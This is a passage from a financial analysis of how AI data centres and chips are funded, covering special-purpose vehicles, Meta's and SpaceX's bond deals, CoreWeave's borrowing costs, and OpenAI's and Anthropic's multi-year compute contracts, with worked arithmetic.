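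The tenant's credit matters most, since its rent is normally the special-purpose vehicle's only income. In the three months to December 2026, the spread on bonds from Black Pearl Compute, which leases a data centre to Amazon, widened by 61 basis points. The spread on bonds for Galaxy's Helios campus, which has CoreWeave as its tenant, widened by 290 basis points over the same period, according to CNA.

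A lease also has to last long enough to repay the debt. KBRA considered it a strength of the Michigan project that the SPV could repay the notes without the tenant renewing. In a $38 billion project by the developer Vantage, with sites in Texas and Wisconsin, the lease outlasts the loan. Oracle signed for 15 years, but the loan comes due in five, so Vantage will presumably have to refinance it at whatever rate lenders then want. Mint's *Three AI megadeals are breaking new ground on Wall Street* reports that the loan pays about 6.4%, almost two percentage points more than Oracle's comparable bonds yielded at the time. More than 30 banks took part, compared with the usual maximum of a dozen. Only KBRA rated the loan, which ruled out a group of funds that control about $1.3 trillion but need a rating from Fitch, Moody's or S&P.

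A half-built data centre earns no rent, so lenders want to know who pays if construction runs late. In November, S&P cut the rating on Edged Compute's secured bonds from BB+ to BB because delays in power transmission had pushed the opening of its Chicago site into 2028. The Michigan lenders have some protection against delays because the tenant's rent starts on a fixed date and a parent company guarantees that the project will be finished.

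Once a data centre is open and earning rent, its owner can securitise it, which means selling notes to investors and repaying them from the rent. These investors take no construction risk because the data centre is already built. KBRA (2026) rated one such deal for an 80 MW data centre in Virginia. Its single tenant, a hyperscaler, pays $65.1 million a year and has 13.8 years left on its lease.

Resale value is a bigger worry with chips, and lenders can protect themselves by lending less than the chips cost. In early 2026, Apollo led a $3.5 billion loan to a fund buying $5.4 billion of computing equipment for xAI (Apollo, 2026). The loan was 65% of the cost, so the equipment could lose a third of its value before it was worth less than the debt. Lenders can also ask a stronger company for a backstop, as they did with Broadcom for Anthropic's chips.

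### Meta's campuses in Louisiana and Texas

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana has a very strong tenant and an unusually short lease. Its SPV, Beignet Investor, sold $27 billion of bonds in October 2025 that pay 6.58% and run to 2049. The bond manager Pimco bought $18 billion of them. Blue Owl, an investment firm, put in about $3 billion for 80% of the venture, and Meta kept 20% in return for the $1.3 billion it had already spent.

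Verdict reports that Blue Owl contributed about $7 billion, but that probably includes borrowed money, because Meta said debt would fund part of what Blue Owl raised. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025) puts the development cost at about $27 billion. The bonds and equity total about $31 billion. Most of the extra $4 billion or so may be for paying interest until Meta's rent begins, which Fitzgerald dates to 2029.

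Meta can leave every four years, whereas leases with hyperscalers typically last at least ten, according to Bisnow. Few investors would buy a 24-year bond backed by a four-year lease, so Meta added a residual value guarantee that covers the first 16 years. If Meta left, Blue Owl would sell the campus and repay the bondholders first and then itself. If the sale did not cover the bonds and Blue Owl's investment with a modest profit, Meta would pay the difference, up to a cap.

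Meta repeated the arrangement in July 2026 for a 1 GW campus in El Paso, Texas, where funds managed by BlackRock own 80% of the venture. According to Meta (2026), the development cost is about $14 billion and the venture's debt is $12.5 billion. The lease has a first term of four years and four options to extend, which could bring the total to 20 years. The guaranteed value starts at about $13 billion, slightly more than the debt, and falls over time.

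The guarantee has to fall slowly enough to stay above the debt. If the SPV makes level payments over 20 years at the bonds' yield of about 7.5%, it pays $1.2 billion a year, and the debt shrinks like this:

| Meta leaves after | Debt still owed |
|---|---|
| 4 years | $11.2B |
| 8 years | $9.5B |
| 12 years | $7.2B |
| 16 years | $4.1B |

(All arithmetic.)

Suppose Meta leaves after eight years, when the guaranteed value is $10 billion and the campus is worth $6 billion. Meta would owe the $4 billion difference, and the bondholders could be repaid in full. If Meta stays beyond year 16, its rent covers the last four years of debt. The bondholders lose money only if Meta cannot pay, or if the guarantee does not apply because its conditions, which Meta has not spelled out publicly, are not met. BlackRock's funds take the first loss in those cases, but their equity is small.

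The bonds for both campuses carried an A+ rating, one notch below Meta's own AA-. IBTimes UK's *Meta Pays 7.5% on $12.5 Billion Data Centre Debt* quotes an S&P analyst calling the Texas arrangement "a very robust structure". Investors were less enthusiastic, ordering up to $20 billion of the Texas bonds, only 1.6 times the amount on sale. The Business Times' *BlackRock raises US$12.5 billion of debt for Meta data centre* reports that the spread stayed at the 2.875 percentage points first discussed, although banks can usually lower it during an investment-grade sale. By then, the Louisiana bonds had fallen to about 96 cents on the dollar.

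### SpaceX's Saturn Funding Trust

Chips don't last long enough to back a 20-year bond, so SpaceX's lenders want their money back within about five years. In November 2026, Apollo and Goldman Sachs arranged about $44 billion for Saturn Funding Trust, an SPV that finances Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips for SpaceX. ABC Money's *Apollo, Goldman price $44bn SpaceX financing for GPU buildout* (2026) calls it the largest chip financing completed so far. Strong demand allowed the arrangers to increase the deal from the original $40 billion.

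About $32 billion of the money came from bonds, and the rest from a secured loan and more junior debt. *SpaceX Anleihe* (2026) gives the terms of three classes:

| Class | Amount | Coupon | Final maturity | Rating (Moody's / KBRA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-2 | $4.4B | 7.666% | 2031 | A3 / A- |
| A-3 | $25.2B | 8.259% | 2033 | A3 / A- |
| B | $2.6B | 8.759% | 2033 | not given |

The classes let investors choose how much risk to take. The trust pays the senior classes before the junior ones, so the junior investors take the first losses in return for a higher coupon. El Cronista's *El sueño espacial de Musk choca con sus prestamistas* reports that the main bond's principal should be repaid in under four years, well before its final maturity.

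SpaceX leases each batch of chips for five years to five years and three months. Each quarter it pays in advance one-twentieth of the financed cost, plus fixed interest on the balance and some running expenses, according to OKDiario's *Es oficial* (2026). On $40 billion at 8.26%, these terms imply rent of about $10.9 billion in the first full year and $8.2 billion in the last, before running expenses. SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $14.6 billion, or about $58 billion annualised, so the first year's rent would equal nearly a fifth of annualised revenue.

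The lease is "hell or high water", meaning SpaceX has to pay even if the chips break, become obsolete or lose money. It is also triple-net, so SpaceX covers the running costs. Tom's Hardware's *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* compares the deal to aircraft leasing, in which a leasing company buys jets and rents them to an airline. But a leasing company can fly a repossessed jet to another airline and expect it to work for decades. Saturn's lenders would have to remove the chips from data centres that SpaceX mostly owns, then find buyers with enough power and cooling to run them.

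The chips cost about $47.3 billion, so the debt starts at 93% of their value. If the trust uses all the principal payments in the rent to repay its debt, its lenders need the chips to keep the following value:

| Years into the lease | Debt still owed | Resale value needed, as share of the chips' cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35.2B | 74% |
| 2 | $26.4B | 56% |
| 3 | $17.6B | 37% |
| 4 | $8.8B | 19% |

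(All arithmetic, treating the chips as one batch.)

Used H100 systems have sold for less than half the price of new ones by their third year. To be repaid from a sale of the chips, Saturn's lenders would need 56% of the new price at the start of that year, falling to 37% by the end. That leaves thin cover, especially early in the year, and selling $47 billion of chips at once would push the price down. The senior investors face less risk than the lenders as a whole because the junior classes absorb losses first.

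SpaceX bears every loss as long as it can pay. Moody's emphasises that the notes depend on the credit of this one company, yet it rates the senior classes A3, one notch above the Baa1 it gave SpaceX in June, according to CNA's *SpaceX gets investment-grade ratings with stable outlook from top agencies*. The agencies base their ratings partly on the hell-or-high-water clause, which stops SpaceX from abandoning a lease it can afford but cannot make an insolvent company pay. The extra notch could still be justified, because a troubled SpaceX would probably keep paying for chips it needs to earn revenue.

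Investors demanded about 8.3% on the largest class of notes, when SpaceX's ordinary bonds due in 2031 yielded about 7.2%, so they did not treat the notes as safer than SpaceX's own debt. Some of that gap probably compensated them for the notes' novelty. An analyst at CreditSights, a research firm, thinks the arrangers set a generous yield to attract traditional bond buyers, and the notes briefly traded at 101% of face value soon after the sale.

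Lenders also worried that SpaceX, which plans data centres in orbit, might launch the chips used as collateral into space. They asked for a clause forbidding this. SpaceX says it will use the chips on Earth, but it is unclear whether the final contract requires that.

### CoreWeave's two interest rates

Chip-backed loans are sometimes the only debt a financially weaker company can afford. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded about 17.5% in December 2026, while its next chip-backed loan was expected to yield 7% to 7.5% and cover more than 90% of the spending it would fund.

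The same company can face such different rates because the two groups of lenders have different claims. Typically, a subsidiary holds the chips and the customer's contract, and it must pay the chip lenders before it passes any money to the parent. Suppose a CoreWeave subsidiary buys $10 billion of chips with a $9 billion loan at 7.25%, repaid in level payments of $2.2 billion a year over five years. If it has $2.5 billion a year left from the customer's payments after running costs, $0.3 billion reaches CoreWeave. A 12% fall in that $2.5 billion would leave nothing for CoreWeave, but the chip lenders would still be paid in full. The unsecured bondholders depend on what is left over from many such subsidiaries.

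| Company | Yield on the SPV's or chip-backed debt | Yield on the company's unsecured bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Hyperion, October 2025 | 6.58% | 5.5% |
| SpaceX, Saturn, November 2026 | about 8.3% | about 7.2% |
| CoreWeave, December 2026 | 7–7.5% | about 17.5% |

Meta and SpaceX each paid about 1.1 percentage points more by borrowing through an SPV, while CoreWeave paid about ten points less. Investors can already lend to Meta as a whole, so a bond tied to one campus is a more complicated version of a loan they can make elsewhere. At CoreWeave, the collateral and the customer's contract are worth much more to a lender than a general claim on the company. The chip loan may be cheaper than Saturn's notes because CoreWeave's customers have stronger credit than CoreWeave, although the available reports do not name the customers behind the loan.

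CoreWeave says it plans to avoid more unsecured borrowing at such yields through 2027, but it still has to fund the last 10% of each purchase. If it borrowed that part at 17.5%, the average interest rate on the whole purchase would be about 8.3% by this report's calculation, which is bearable. However, each new secured loan puts more of the company's assets out of reach of its unsecured lenders.

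### Deals that investors resisted

A good tenant does not always make up for a weak developer. CleanSpark, which is developing a data centre for Meta, had to offer investors large concessions to get financing in September 2026, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. Meta's lease helps lenders only once there is a building to rent, so until then they depend on the developer.

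The following month, Volta Infrastructure Holdings, an AI cloud company, sought a $5 billion loan for a project in Norway that Anthropic is backing. It offered a yield of about 11% and agreed to repay all the principal over the life of the loan, which Mint's *Elon Musk’s big borrowing spree after SpaceX’s equity issue* describes as unusual for this kind of corporate loan. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, read the high rate and a provision tied to credit ratings as signs that lenders are nervous.

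Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, went further in October. The Daily Upside's *Meta, SpaceX Detail New Financing Plans as Capital Squeeze Hits AI Industry* (2026) quotes him as saying that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. SpaceX competes with those companies to rent out computing, so he is not a neutral observer. CoreWeave's and Volta's terms suggest that lenders were still willing to lend to them, but wanted collateral, quick repayment or a very high yield. A developer can accept those terms more easily for a $5 billion project than for a $100 billion one.

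### Whether these structures hide debt

Critics of these deals object that a company can owe tens of billions of dollars that do not appear among its debts. Meta's leases show how this happens. Under US accounting rules, a tenant records a liability when its lease begins, equal to the present value of the payments it has committed to. The tenant includes optional extensions only if it is reasonably certain to use them. If the rent in El Paso just covers the SPV's debt payments, a 20-year lease would put $12.5 billion on Meta's balance sheet, while a four-year lease would put only $4.1 billion there (calculated at 7.5%). The tenant includes a residual value guarantee only to the extent that it will probably have to pay.

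Meta has committed to fund 20% of the two campuses' combined $41 billion cost, or about $8.2 billion. Fitzgerald, who has tracked hyperscalers' capex for years, did not know whether Meta's reported capex would include that money.

Most of Saturn's $40 billion should appear in SpaceX's accounts as the chips arrive and the lease payments begin, even though the bonds are the trust's debt. SpaceX calls the contract a finance lease, and US rules require a tenant to record a finance lease as a liability. But El Cronista reports that Saturn's designers wanted to keep the debt off SpaceX's balance sheet and protect its credit rating, and Tom's Hardware also describes it as off the books.

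Defenders of these deals can reply that nobody is deceived and that the risk goes to investors who want it. Meta published the size of its Texas guarantee. The buyers include Pimco, BlackRock and KKR, which can read a lease and charge for the risks in it. Meta's extra 1.1 percentage points on Hyperion come to about $290 million in the first full year of interest, by our calculation, so investors are being paid to take on some risk.

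However, these deals shift little risk from the companies to the investors. If the Texas campus loses value and Meta leaves, Meta covers most of the loss. If Saturn's chips become obsolete, SpaceX keeps paying. The investors mainly take the risk that Meta or SpaceX will default, the same risk they would take by buying that company's ordinary bonds. The credit ratings fit this view, since the agencies rate the SPVs' debt within one notch of the tenant's own debt.

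A lender to Meta should add the two campuses' $39.5 billion of bonds to Meta's own debt, although "hidden" is too strong a word for obligations that a company has announced in a press release. Lenders to the SPV take on complexity, the risk of delay and bonds that are harder to sell, and John Han of F/m Investments, quoted by CNA, questions whether a slightly higher yield than on a hyperscaler's own bonds compensates them. Investors were still asking CreditSights how strong Saturn's lease was, according to Sada El-Balad's *شركات التكنولوجيا تبتكر أساليب تمويل جديدة لتمويل استثمارات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

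Companies accept the extra cost because they expect a data centre to earn far more than one or two percentage points of interest. An SPV with a high rating can also sell bonds in the US investment-grade market, which Sada El-Balad puts at $8.5 trillion. Whether that brings in new money depends on how investors classify the bonds. A fund that has reached its limit on Meta can't buy Beignet's bonds if it counts them as Meta's, but an infrastructure or asset-backed fund that buys them might never have bought Meta's ordinary bonds.

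### An SPV for the model cluster

The model cluster would need two SPVs, because its buildings can support 20 years of debt and its chips only about five. With a tenant as strong as Meta or SpaceX, lenders might lend the same shares of the cost as in El Paso (89%) and Saturn (93%). For a weaker tenant, the table uses the 65% that Apollo's group lent on xAI's chips, an assumed 70% for the buildings, and Volta's 11% yield.

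| | Strong tenant | Weak tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Debt on buildings and power ($35B) | $31.2B | $24.5B |
| Debt on servers and networking ($65B) | $60.5B | $42.1B |
| Total debt | $91.7B | $66.6B |
| Equity needed | $8.3B | $33.4B |
| Interest and principal, first full year | $19.5B | $15.6B |

(All arithmetic. The strong tenant's rates are 7.5% on the buildings and 8.26% on the servers. The server debt has equal principal payments over five years, and the building debt has level payments over 20.)

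The weak tenant's debt payments are lower only because its SPVs borrow less. Their shareholders would have to put in four times as much equity and expect a high return on it. The strong tenant's payments are above the $16.9 billion annual capital charge calculated earlier, mainly because lenders want their money back in five years, while the servers should last six. The payments fall to about $15.5 billion by the fifth year, and after that the servers carry no debt.

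Each loan would set a record. The server debt would be almost 1.4 times the whole Saturn financing, and the building debt would be larger than Hyperion's. Saturn's arrangers lined up buyers for more than $19 billion of the bonds before opening the main sale, and the model cluster's arrangers would probably need to do the same on a larger scale.

Lenders could not count on re-letting the buildings to recover their money. The tenant of KBRA's Virginia data centre pays about $0.8 million a year per megawatt. At that rent, the model cluster's 2.3 GW would bring in $1.9 billion a year, less than the $3.1 billion of payments on the strong tenant's building debt (arithmetic). Rents on newer leases may well be higher, but a replacement tenant would also have to want most of the site. The SPVs could borrow $90 billion only if one very creditworthy company promised nearly $20 billion a year in rent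 before construction began, or guaranteed the debt in some other way.

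## Signing multi-year compute contracts, from Stargate onward

AI laboratories have already signed contracts as large as the one that lenders to the model cluster would want. OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy such a cluster outright, but they can promise years of payments to an owner that borrows the money. The promise's value to a lender depends on whether the laboratory can back out and who pays if it runs out of cash.

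### How a contract gets a cluster built

In a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays for an agreed amount of capacity whether or not it uses it. Cloud companies often set a minimum spend instead, which has the same effect:

total payment = actual use or the agreed minimum, whichever is larger

Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud division by April 2036. According to Mint's *Explained*, a clause called a true-up enforces this commitment. If Anthropic used only $80 billion of computing, it would owe Amazon the other $30 billion.

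The owner can borrow against such a contract as it would against a lease, and the laboratory has to raise only each year's payment. For the model cluster, that payment would be $18 billion to $20 billion, covering the capital charge at 7% plus electricity. Over the servers' six-year life, the contract would total $110 billion to $120 billion (arithmetic). That is about the size of Anthropic's deal with Amazon, although Anthropic has ten years to spend the money.

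Epoch AI estimates that a very large data centre takes two to three years from planning to use, so a laboratory has to sign contracts long before it knows what its next models will earn. Epoch AI expects investors to respond by committing money in stages and checking the returns before each one. Some contracts are also staged, with payments or financing that depend on the delivery of each batch of capacity.

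Lenders usually want a financially stronger company between themselves and the AI lab. OpenAI has no official credit rating, which makes it hard to borrow cheaply, according to TechCentral.ie. At a site in New Mexico, OpenAI will pay Oracle for computing, Oracle will pay rent to the developer, and the developer will repay its banks. The banks therefore depend on Oracle, which in turn depends on OpenAI.

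Bernstein puts OpenAI's agreements with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon at five to eight years each, according to 杨 (2026), in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. Oracle's data-centre leases run for 15 to 19 years, so if OpenAI doesn't renew, Oracle will have to find another customer for buildings it must keep renting for about another decade.

### Ambitions, letters of intent and contracts

The same gigawatt of computing capacity can appear in the news several times before anyone uses it. It may start as an ambition that commits nobody, such as the 30 GW that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has talked of developing. A letter of intent records what two companies expect to agree, but usually neither can force the other to go ahead. OpenAI and Nvidia signed one in September 2025 for at least 10 GW of Nvidia's systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion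 saga detailed*.

A company that breaks a binding contract owes money, but many binding contracts have conditions or exits. A lender can lend against one after reading its exits, but should give almost no weight to an ambition or a letter of intent. TechCentral.ie reports that critics have questioned how reliable OpenAI's non-binding spending commitments are. Capacity is in service only once the chips are running, which is typically when customers start to pay.

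### Stargate

President Trump announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on AI data centres in the United States, in January 2025 with OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. The three companies and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, were to share the cost, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

The $500 billion was a target, and the four companies had not set that much money aside. LeMagIT's *IA américaine : Stargate abandonne son premier datacenter* argues that the early funding amounted to little more than SoftBank's promise to contribute when necessary and two data centres in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle had planned to occupy anyway. That account is hostile, but it fits the way later sites were financed, with much of the money coming from banks that lent against Oracle's leases.

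Abilene has eight buildings and a planned capacity of 1.2 GW. In March 2026, two buildings were running and the developer, Crusoe, expected to finish the other six by mid-year. Epoch AI's records show 824 MW of server power there in late 2026, which comes to about 1 GW with cooling and electrical losses at a PUE of 1.2. Most of the campus was therefore working, though it was somewhat behind schedule.

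Oracle and OpenAI also discussed expanding Abilene to about 2 GW but dropped the idea in March. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled* relays Bloomberg's explanation that the financing terms were difficult and OpenAI kept changing its forecasts of how much capacity it needed. The Information instead reported that power for the expansion was about a year away, and that by then Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems would have made the planned chips a generation old. Both explanations may be true, since lenders have good reason to ask for tougher terms on a data center that will open with outdated chips.

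Oracle called the cancellation reports "false and incorrect" (Tom's Hardware, *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports*, 2026), but it did not deny dropping the Abilene expansion. OpenAI said it had chosen to put the capacity elsewhere. LeMagIT wrongly reported that the two companies were abandoning Abilene altogether. OpenAI was still using the site in late 2026.

In late 2025, OpenAI announced further campuses in Shackelford and Milam counties in Texas, Doña Ana County in New Mexico, Lordstown in Ohio, and Wisconsin, according to TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*. Another is under way near Detroit. In Shackelford County, construction was well advanced by October 2026, and in November Texas permitted 2,582 MW of gas engines on the site. The previous permit was for 709 MW, less than half of what the campus needs, according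 to Thomas's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (2026). Texas's governor-elect has said she would pause new data-centre permits, so power may be harder to get for later projects in the state.

In August 2026, OpenAI also leased a 10 GW campus from SoftBank's SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). At the model cluster's price per gigawatt, building and equipping the campus would cost about $435 billion, nearly as much as all of Stargate.

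| | Announced | Contracted | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | about 2 GW | 1.2 GW | 0.8 GW of servers, late 2026 |
| Oracle's other capacity for OpenAI | up to 4.5 GW | 4.5 GW | — |
| New Mexico, probably part of that 4.5 GW | 2.45 GW | 2.45 GW | none, due in 2028 |
| SB Energy campus | 10 GW | 10 GW | — |
| Nvidia systems for OpenAI | at least 10 GW | none, letter of intent | — |
| OpenAI, all suppliers | 30 GW | — | 1.9 GW, end of 2025 |

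(The rows overlap, so they cannot be added up, and the companies do not always specify the kind of gigawatt. Dashes mark figures that the sources do not give. The table leaves out Stargate UAE.)

### Oracle's contract and the New Mexico notice

Oracle agreed in July 2025 to develop up to 4.5 GW for OpenAI, and said in March 2026 that it had finished leasing the sites. Bernstein values Oracle's contract with OpenAI at about $300 billion. If that covers the full 4.5 GW, the price works out to $13.3 billion a year per gigawatt over five years, or $8.3 billion over eight. Epoch AI estimates that a 1 GW site costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run. On these figures, Oracle would earn a good margin on a five-year contract and roughly break even on an eight-year one.

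Oracle has yet to build most of its planned capacity. udn (2026) reports that Oracle plans to add 7 GW over the next few years and pass 10 GW in total by May 2028. OpenAI's 4.5 GW could make up nearly two-thirds of the new capacity.

The New Mexico site, Project Jupiter, is the closest real equivalent to the model cluster, though slightly larger at 2.45 GW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that it will have the computing power of 5.1 million H100s at the end of 2028, nearly three times what OpenAI had from all its suppliers at the end of 2025.

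In September 2026, Oracle sent the developer, a unit of Blue Owl, a force majeure notice over delays in securing power, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026). A force majeure clause excuses or postpones a company's obligation when an event outside its control prevents the company from meeting it. New Mexico's State Land Office had denied permits for the pipeline that will bring gas to the site's fuel cells, and the pipeline had been delayed by nearly six months, to February 2027.

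Oracle wants to keep its lease on a New Mexico data center but postpone the rent. Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project* reports that Oracle could delay the rent by three years if both sides agree that the power problems count as force majeure. Oracle would still pay other costs during the delay and would later owe rent for the full term. It says force majeure notices are common in large projects and do not mean that the site will be late. Blue Owl says its financial commitments have not changed.

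Oracle's request makes sense because OpenAI's bills mostly start when capacity comes into service. If the site opens late, Oracle could owe rent before OpenAI pays it anything.

The developer has an $18 billion construction loan from about 20 banks. The notice did not put that loan in default, but the project's debt was trading below 90 cents on the dollar. At the 6.4% that Vantage pays on its loan for other Oracle sites, interest would be about $1.2 billion a year, or $3.5 billion over a three-year delay. Unless Oracle's interim payments include this interest, Blue Owl and the banks would have to cover it during the delay, even if the contract obliges Oracle to pay the full rent.

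### What OpenAI expects to spend

Five published figures for OpenAI's computing bill range from $600 billion to $1.4 trillion, and they count different things.

| Figure | Reported | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | 2025 | OpenAI's commitments to develop 30 GW |
| about $600B | February 2026 | OpenAI's compute spending through 2030 |
| about $750B | July 2026 | the same projection, raised after new cloud contracts |
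| about $856B | September 2026 | compute and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030, from a July presentation |
| $614B | November 2026 | Bernstein's estimate of spending by 2030 under disclosed contracts |

*OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) reports both the $600 billion figure and the older $1.4 trillion figure. Dividing $1.4 trillion by 30 GW gives $47 billion per gigawatt, close to the full price of building and equipping a data centre. The older figure therefore seems to be the construction cost of everything OpenAI wanted, regardless of who paid for it or when it was finished. The $600 billion covers only OpenAI's own spending through 2030, so the drop between the two figures exaggerates how far OpenAI cut its plans.

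The later increases are more likely to be real. Mint's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* says the total rose to $750 billion because of new agreements with cloud providers. However, Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, warns that the $856 billion may cover a wider category because it includes infrastructure.

OpenAI's forecast of its cash shortfall for the same years fell from $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July. Stan attributes this to partners financing much of the construction. In the totals from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*, revenue of $840 billion, minus $856 billion for computing and $262 billion for everything else, equals −$278 billion, so the shortfall already includes the whole computing bill. Partners' money lets OpenAI pay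 by the year and may push some payments past 2030, but OpenAI also raised its 2030 revenue forecast from about $280 billion to $350 billion, which probably helped more.

For a lender, Bernstein's $614 billion is the most useful figure because it is based on contracts. Bernstein counts about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $138 billion with Amazon, with some of the payments due after 2030. It expects annual spending to peak at $184 billion in 2031 and assumes that every project goes ahead on time, so the actual amount by 2030 could well be lower. The $242 billion difference between Bernstein's figure and OpenAI's own is spending that OpenAI expects but, as far as outsiders can tell, has not signed for.

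### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic disclosed its compute contracts in the prospectus for its 2026 stock-market listing. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists them with their exit terms.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (TPU leases) | $161.2B | five years per lease | only after a default |
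| SpaceX | up to $120.5B | 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google | at least $114.5B | July 2033 | only if Google breaches the contract |
| Amazon | at least $110B | April 2036 | only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9B | May 2033 | breach, or capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | up to $44.6B | 2033 | breach, or missed targets |
| Lambda | $41.3B | 2034 | $34.9B can end if Lambda fails to lease a building in time |
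| AMD | over $20B expected | not stated | only if AMD breaches the contract |
| Google and others, more TPUs | $125–150B, estimated | delivery 2028–2031 | not stated |

Published totals for Anthropic's compute contracts have kept changing. CNA reported in September that a draft prospectus put the total at $518 billion or more, about 80% of which either can't be canceled or must be paid whether or not the compute is used. That 80% matches the draft's contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom, which add up to $414 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that MarketWatch's later figure of $807 billion adds together minimums, maximums and estimates. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that the amended prospectus gives $895.4 billion, though that total runs to 2045.

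Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest contracts with stated amounts will together cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, more than twice Anthropic's annualised revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The SpaceX contract accounts for about $37 billion of that. If Anthropic cancelled that contract, it would still owe about $66 billion a year on the other four, by subtraction.

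The SpaceX contract's $120.5 billion headline figure also overstates the revenue SpaceX can count on. At full delivery, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, but once either side can leave on 90 days' notice, SpaceX can count on only about $9 billion at any moment. SpaceX has no similar right to end its own lease with Saturn Funding Trust. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) quotes an investor who calls the infrastructure companies "the biggest guaranteed winners". That may be true of suppliers whose contracts guarantee minimum payments, as long as Anthropic can pay them.

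### Broadcom's three roles

Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it had signed with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of capacity, starting in 2027. Broadcom helps Google design its TPUs and supplies the systems that Anthropic will use. Anthropic's prospectus also describes Broadcom as a lessor, although special-purpose vehicles funded by outside lenders will own much of the equipment.

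Broadcom will also lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to pay the rent, according to UA.News. The loans are convertible notes, which Broadcom can exchange for shares. CNA's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* reports that this is about a third of the rent on a $125.2 billion lease. The notes pay 9%, but if Anthropic misses revenue targets, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert them at 85% of the market price. On the full $42 billion, Anthropic would then pay about $5.5 billion a year in interest instead of $3.8 billion, or hand over shares worth about $49 billion (calculated from these terms).

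The loan becomes more expensive if Anthropic is doing badly, and it may not be available at all. Anthropic warns that some defaults could make much of its rent due immediately and restrict its use of the $42 billion.

Broadcom's third role is to backstop the debt on the chips. It guarantees up to $29 billion for AI XPV Platform, which borrowed about $35 billion, according to a Broadcom quarterly report cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*. In October, a group of banks and Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion in financing for another vehicle. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the debt still owed, Broadcom must pay the difference.

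Suppose the vehicle owes $40 billion when Anthropic defaults. Broadcom's guarantee covers the lenders up to $29 billion:

| Equipment sells for | Broadcom pays | Lenders lose |
|---|---|---|
| $35B | nothing | $5B |
| $29B | nothing | $11B |
| $20B | $9B | $11B |
| $10B | $19B | $11B |

(All arithmetic.)

The lenders therefore take the first part of any loss, up to 27.5% of the debt, and Broadcom takes the rest. UA.News puts Broadcom's maximum payment on this vehicle at about $43 billion. Andrew Giudici of KBRA warns that TPUs are harder than Nvidia's chips to lease to someone else, because fewer companies use them. This makes Broadcom more likely to have to pay.

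### Whether the money goes in a circle

Supplier financing means a company helps its customers pay for what it sells. In February 2026, Nvidia was close to finalising a $30 billion investment in OpenAI, which uses large numbers of Nvidia's chips, mostly through cloud companies. Nvidia also gave Crusoe a $150 million deposit at Abilene and helped it look for a new tenant, reportedly to keep AMD's chips out of the space. Critics say such deals only move money in a circle and make demand look stronger than it is.

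Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends it all on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker gets its $10 billion back and reports it as revenue, although no outside customer has paid anything. The laboratory now has the chips, and the chipmaker has spent $4 billion making them and received shares in the laboratory instead of cash. If the chipmaker could have sold the chips to someone else, it has given up $10 billion; otherwise, the investment has hidden a lack of demand.

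Comparing a supplier's contribution with its customer's planned spending is a fair test of the charge that the financing is circular. Nvidia's $30 billion equals 3.5% of the $856 billion that OpenAI plans to spend, so nearly all the money has to come from customers, lenders and other investors. Anthropic relies more on its suppliers. It can get $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. The $77 billion total is about a fifth of what it has promised to pay the three companies (own calculation). Amazon releases its share in $5 billion instalments as Anthropic reaches capacity milestones. Circular money on this scale can help Anthropic make its first years of payments, but it cannot cover the full contracts.

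A guarantee is less circular than an investment because Broadcom pays only if Anthropic defaults. Broadcom's two guarantees have helped bring in about $98 billion from outside lenders, many of whom would probably not have lent so much on Anthropic's credit alone. I think this is real funding and a better answer to the critics than Nvidia's investment.

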